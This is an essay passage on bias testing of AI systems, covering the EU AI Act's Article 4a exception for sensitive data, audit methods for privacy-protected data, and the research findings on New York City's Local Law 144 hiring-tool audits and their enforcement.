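A company can use Shao and colleagues' method to correct a model without collecting sensitive data, but it still needs labels for attributes such as gender to check whether the correction worked. For their own check, the researchers derived gender by looking up users' display names in lists of babies' names in England and Wales since 1996, which may be unreliable for users who are older or from Brazil.

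The EU's ban on processing special category data applies to ethnicity but not to gender or age, so it doesn't stop a company from comparing errors for men and women. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) discusses the conflict this ban creates between data-protection law and anti-discrimination law. The original AI Act had an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems.

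A wider exception, Article 4a, replaced it on 27 July 2026. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allows providers and users of other AI systems to process special category data to detect and correct bias that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They may do so only where strictly necessary, a limit that Europe's data-protection authorities had requested in January, the National Law Review reported.

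Six conditions apply. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The company must limit reuse of the data, control who sees them, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why it needed them. The platform in the example could probably use this exception to test for ethnic bias, but the article explicitly does not oblige such companies to test.

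Two of Article 4a's conditions fit poorly with a continuous audit. One bars other parties from accessing the data, so an independent auditor may not be able to check the company's results. The other requires the company to delete the data after correcting a bias, so it needs new data to find out whether the bias has returned. If panel members explicitly consent to repeated, independent tests, the company doesn't need Article 4a and should avoid both problems.

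The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them and report risks. Leaseurope, a trade association, reports that the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

The criteria for passing a bias test are also undecided. Napolitano (2026) explains in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that a technical standard, whose draft opened for public comment in October 2026, will help determine how companies should test for bias.

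### What auditors need to see

The preference for anonymised data can make audits less accurate. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether offenders would reoffend and the other predicting people's healthcare coverage. They gave a simulated auditor either totals, individual records with the model's predictions, or individual records without them, and had it estimate how far the model's results differed between groups. Even for this simple task, removing or blurring details in the individual records to protect privacy could make the estimates badly wrong.

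Releasing totals can work better. A company could release the number of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, with a little random noise added so that nobody can work out one person's record. This protects privacy well because one person barely changes a large total, though it works less well for small groups. The auditor must also trust that the company counted correctly and left nobody out. Zaccour and colleagues warn that a company could hide its system's bias by handing over poor data and claiming to have cooperated.

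Ideally, an auditor would run the age-guessing model on the panel's posts and count the results. The auditor would then not have to trust the company's totals, even if the company did not reveal how the model works.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year and must publish a summary. The law doesn't target predictions from social media, but it would probably cover a tool that scored applicants' personalities from their posts.

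Auditors must report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to reach any particular ratio.

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that the ratio has a practical advantage, since auditors can calculate it without knowing which applicants were good. For the same reason, it can't show whether the tool selected the right people. A tool that chose good men but picked women at random would have a perfect ratio if it selected both groups at the same rate.

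For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone, which supports testing combinations.

Many results were uncertain because 83% of the audits included applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Suppose that 50 more people had applied in the example above without giving their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their ratio 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under such extreme assumptions. The figure was 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of race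 and sex as the others.

Some audits provided very little information about real applicants. The law lets auditors use invented test data when they have too few real records, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes little or no data from its own applicants.

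The yearly repetition didn't work well either. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old report at the same web address, and the reports often gave no version number, so nobody could tell whether a change in the results came from a new model or from different applicants. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive and version numbers.

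For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. That doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. But the city did little to find violations. State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The state's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to adopt most of the state's recommendations.

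Even a properly conducted audit can miss bias if it covers too little of the process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant, so a New York-style audit would have found nothing wrong. But the selection ratio between the sexes was 0.79 in shortlists for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 in those for full-time jobs, and there were pay gaps in 15 of 20 sectors. An equivalent audit of the age-guessing system would also follow people through the appeal, because a test of the model alone won't reveal whether dialect speakers wait longer to have their accounts restored.

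Outside audits have sometimes led to action where compulsory ones might not. Napolitano reports that the campaign group Global Witness investigated who saw job adverts on Facebook and found a large gender gap. The Dutch human-rights institute and the French equality regulator then ruled in 2025 that the delivery of the adverts was discriminatory. Global Witness had an advantage over the New York auditors because it was not working for the company it tested.

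### Fair systems that should not be used

A system can pass all of these tests and still be harmful. Software that identified ICE's critics with equal accuracy in every group would still single people out for lawful speech, and a landlord could use predictions that were just as fair to reject supporters of rent control. An audit that made either system more accurate could increase the danger to the people it correctly identified.

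A successful audit can also help to sell such a system. One hiring-software vendor in the study by Gerchick and colleagues wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The published version of the audit did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group. A buyer who reads such a claim may stop asking whether a computer should screen people on those features at all.

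Zaccour and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars think numerical tests distract from the causes of discrimination. They reply that such tests can reveal disparities that would otherwise go unnoticed and can inform policy. The Facebook rulings support this reply, since regulators acted only after somebody had counted who saw the adverts. This is a good argument for auditing systems already in use, but it doesn't help justify introducing a new system.

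The decision whether to use a system therefore has to come before the audit, and people outside the company should have a say in it. For the age-guessing system, they might ask whether protecting teenagers requires reading everyone's posts, or whether the platform could give all users the safer settings and let them opt out. If they accept the system, step four should include a limit at which the company switches it off.
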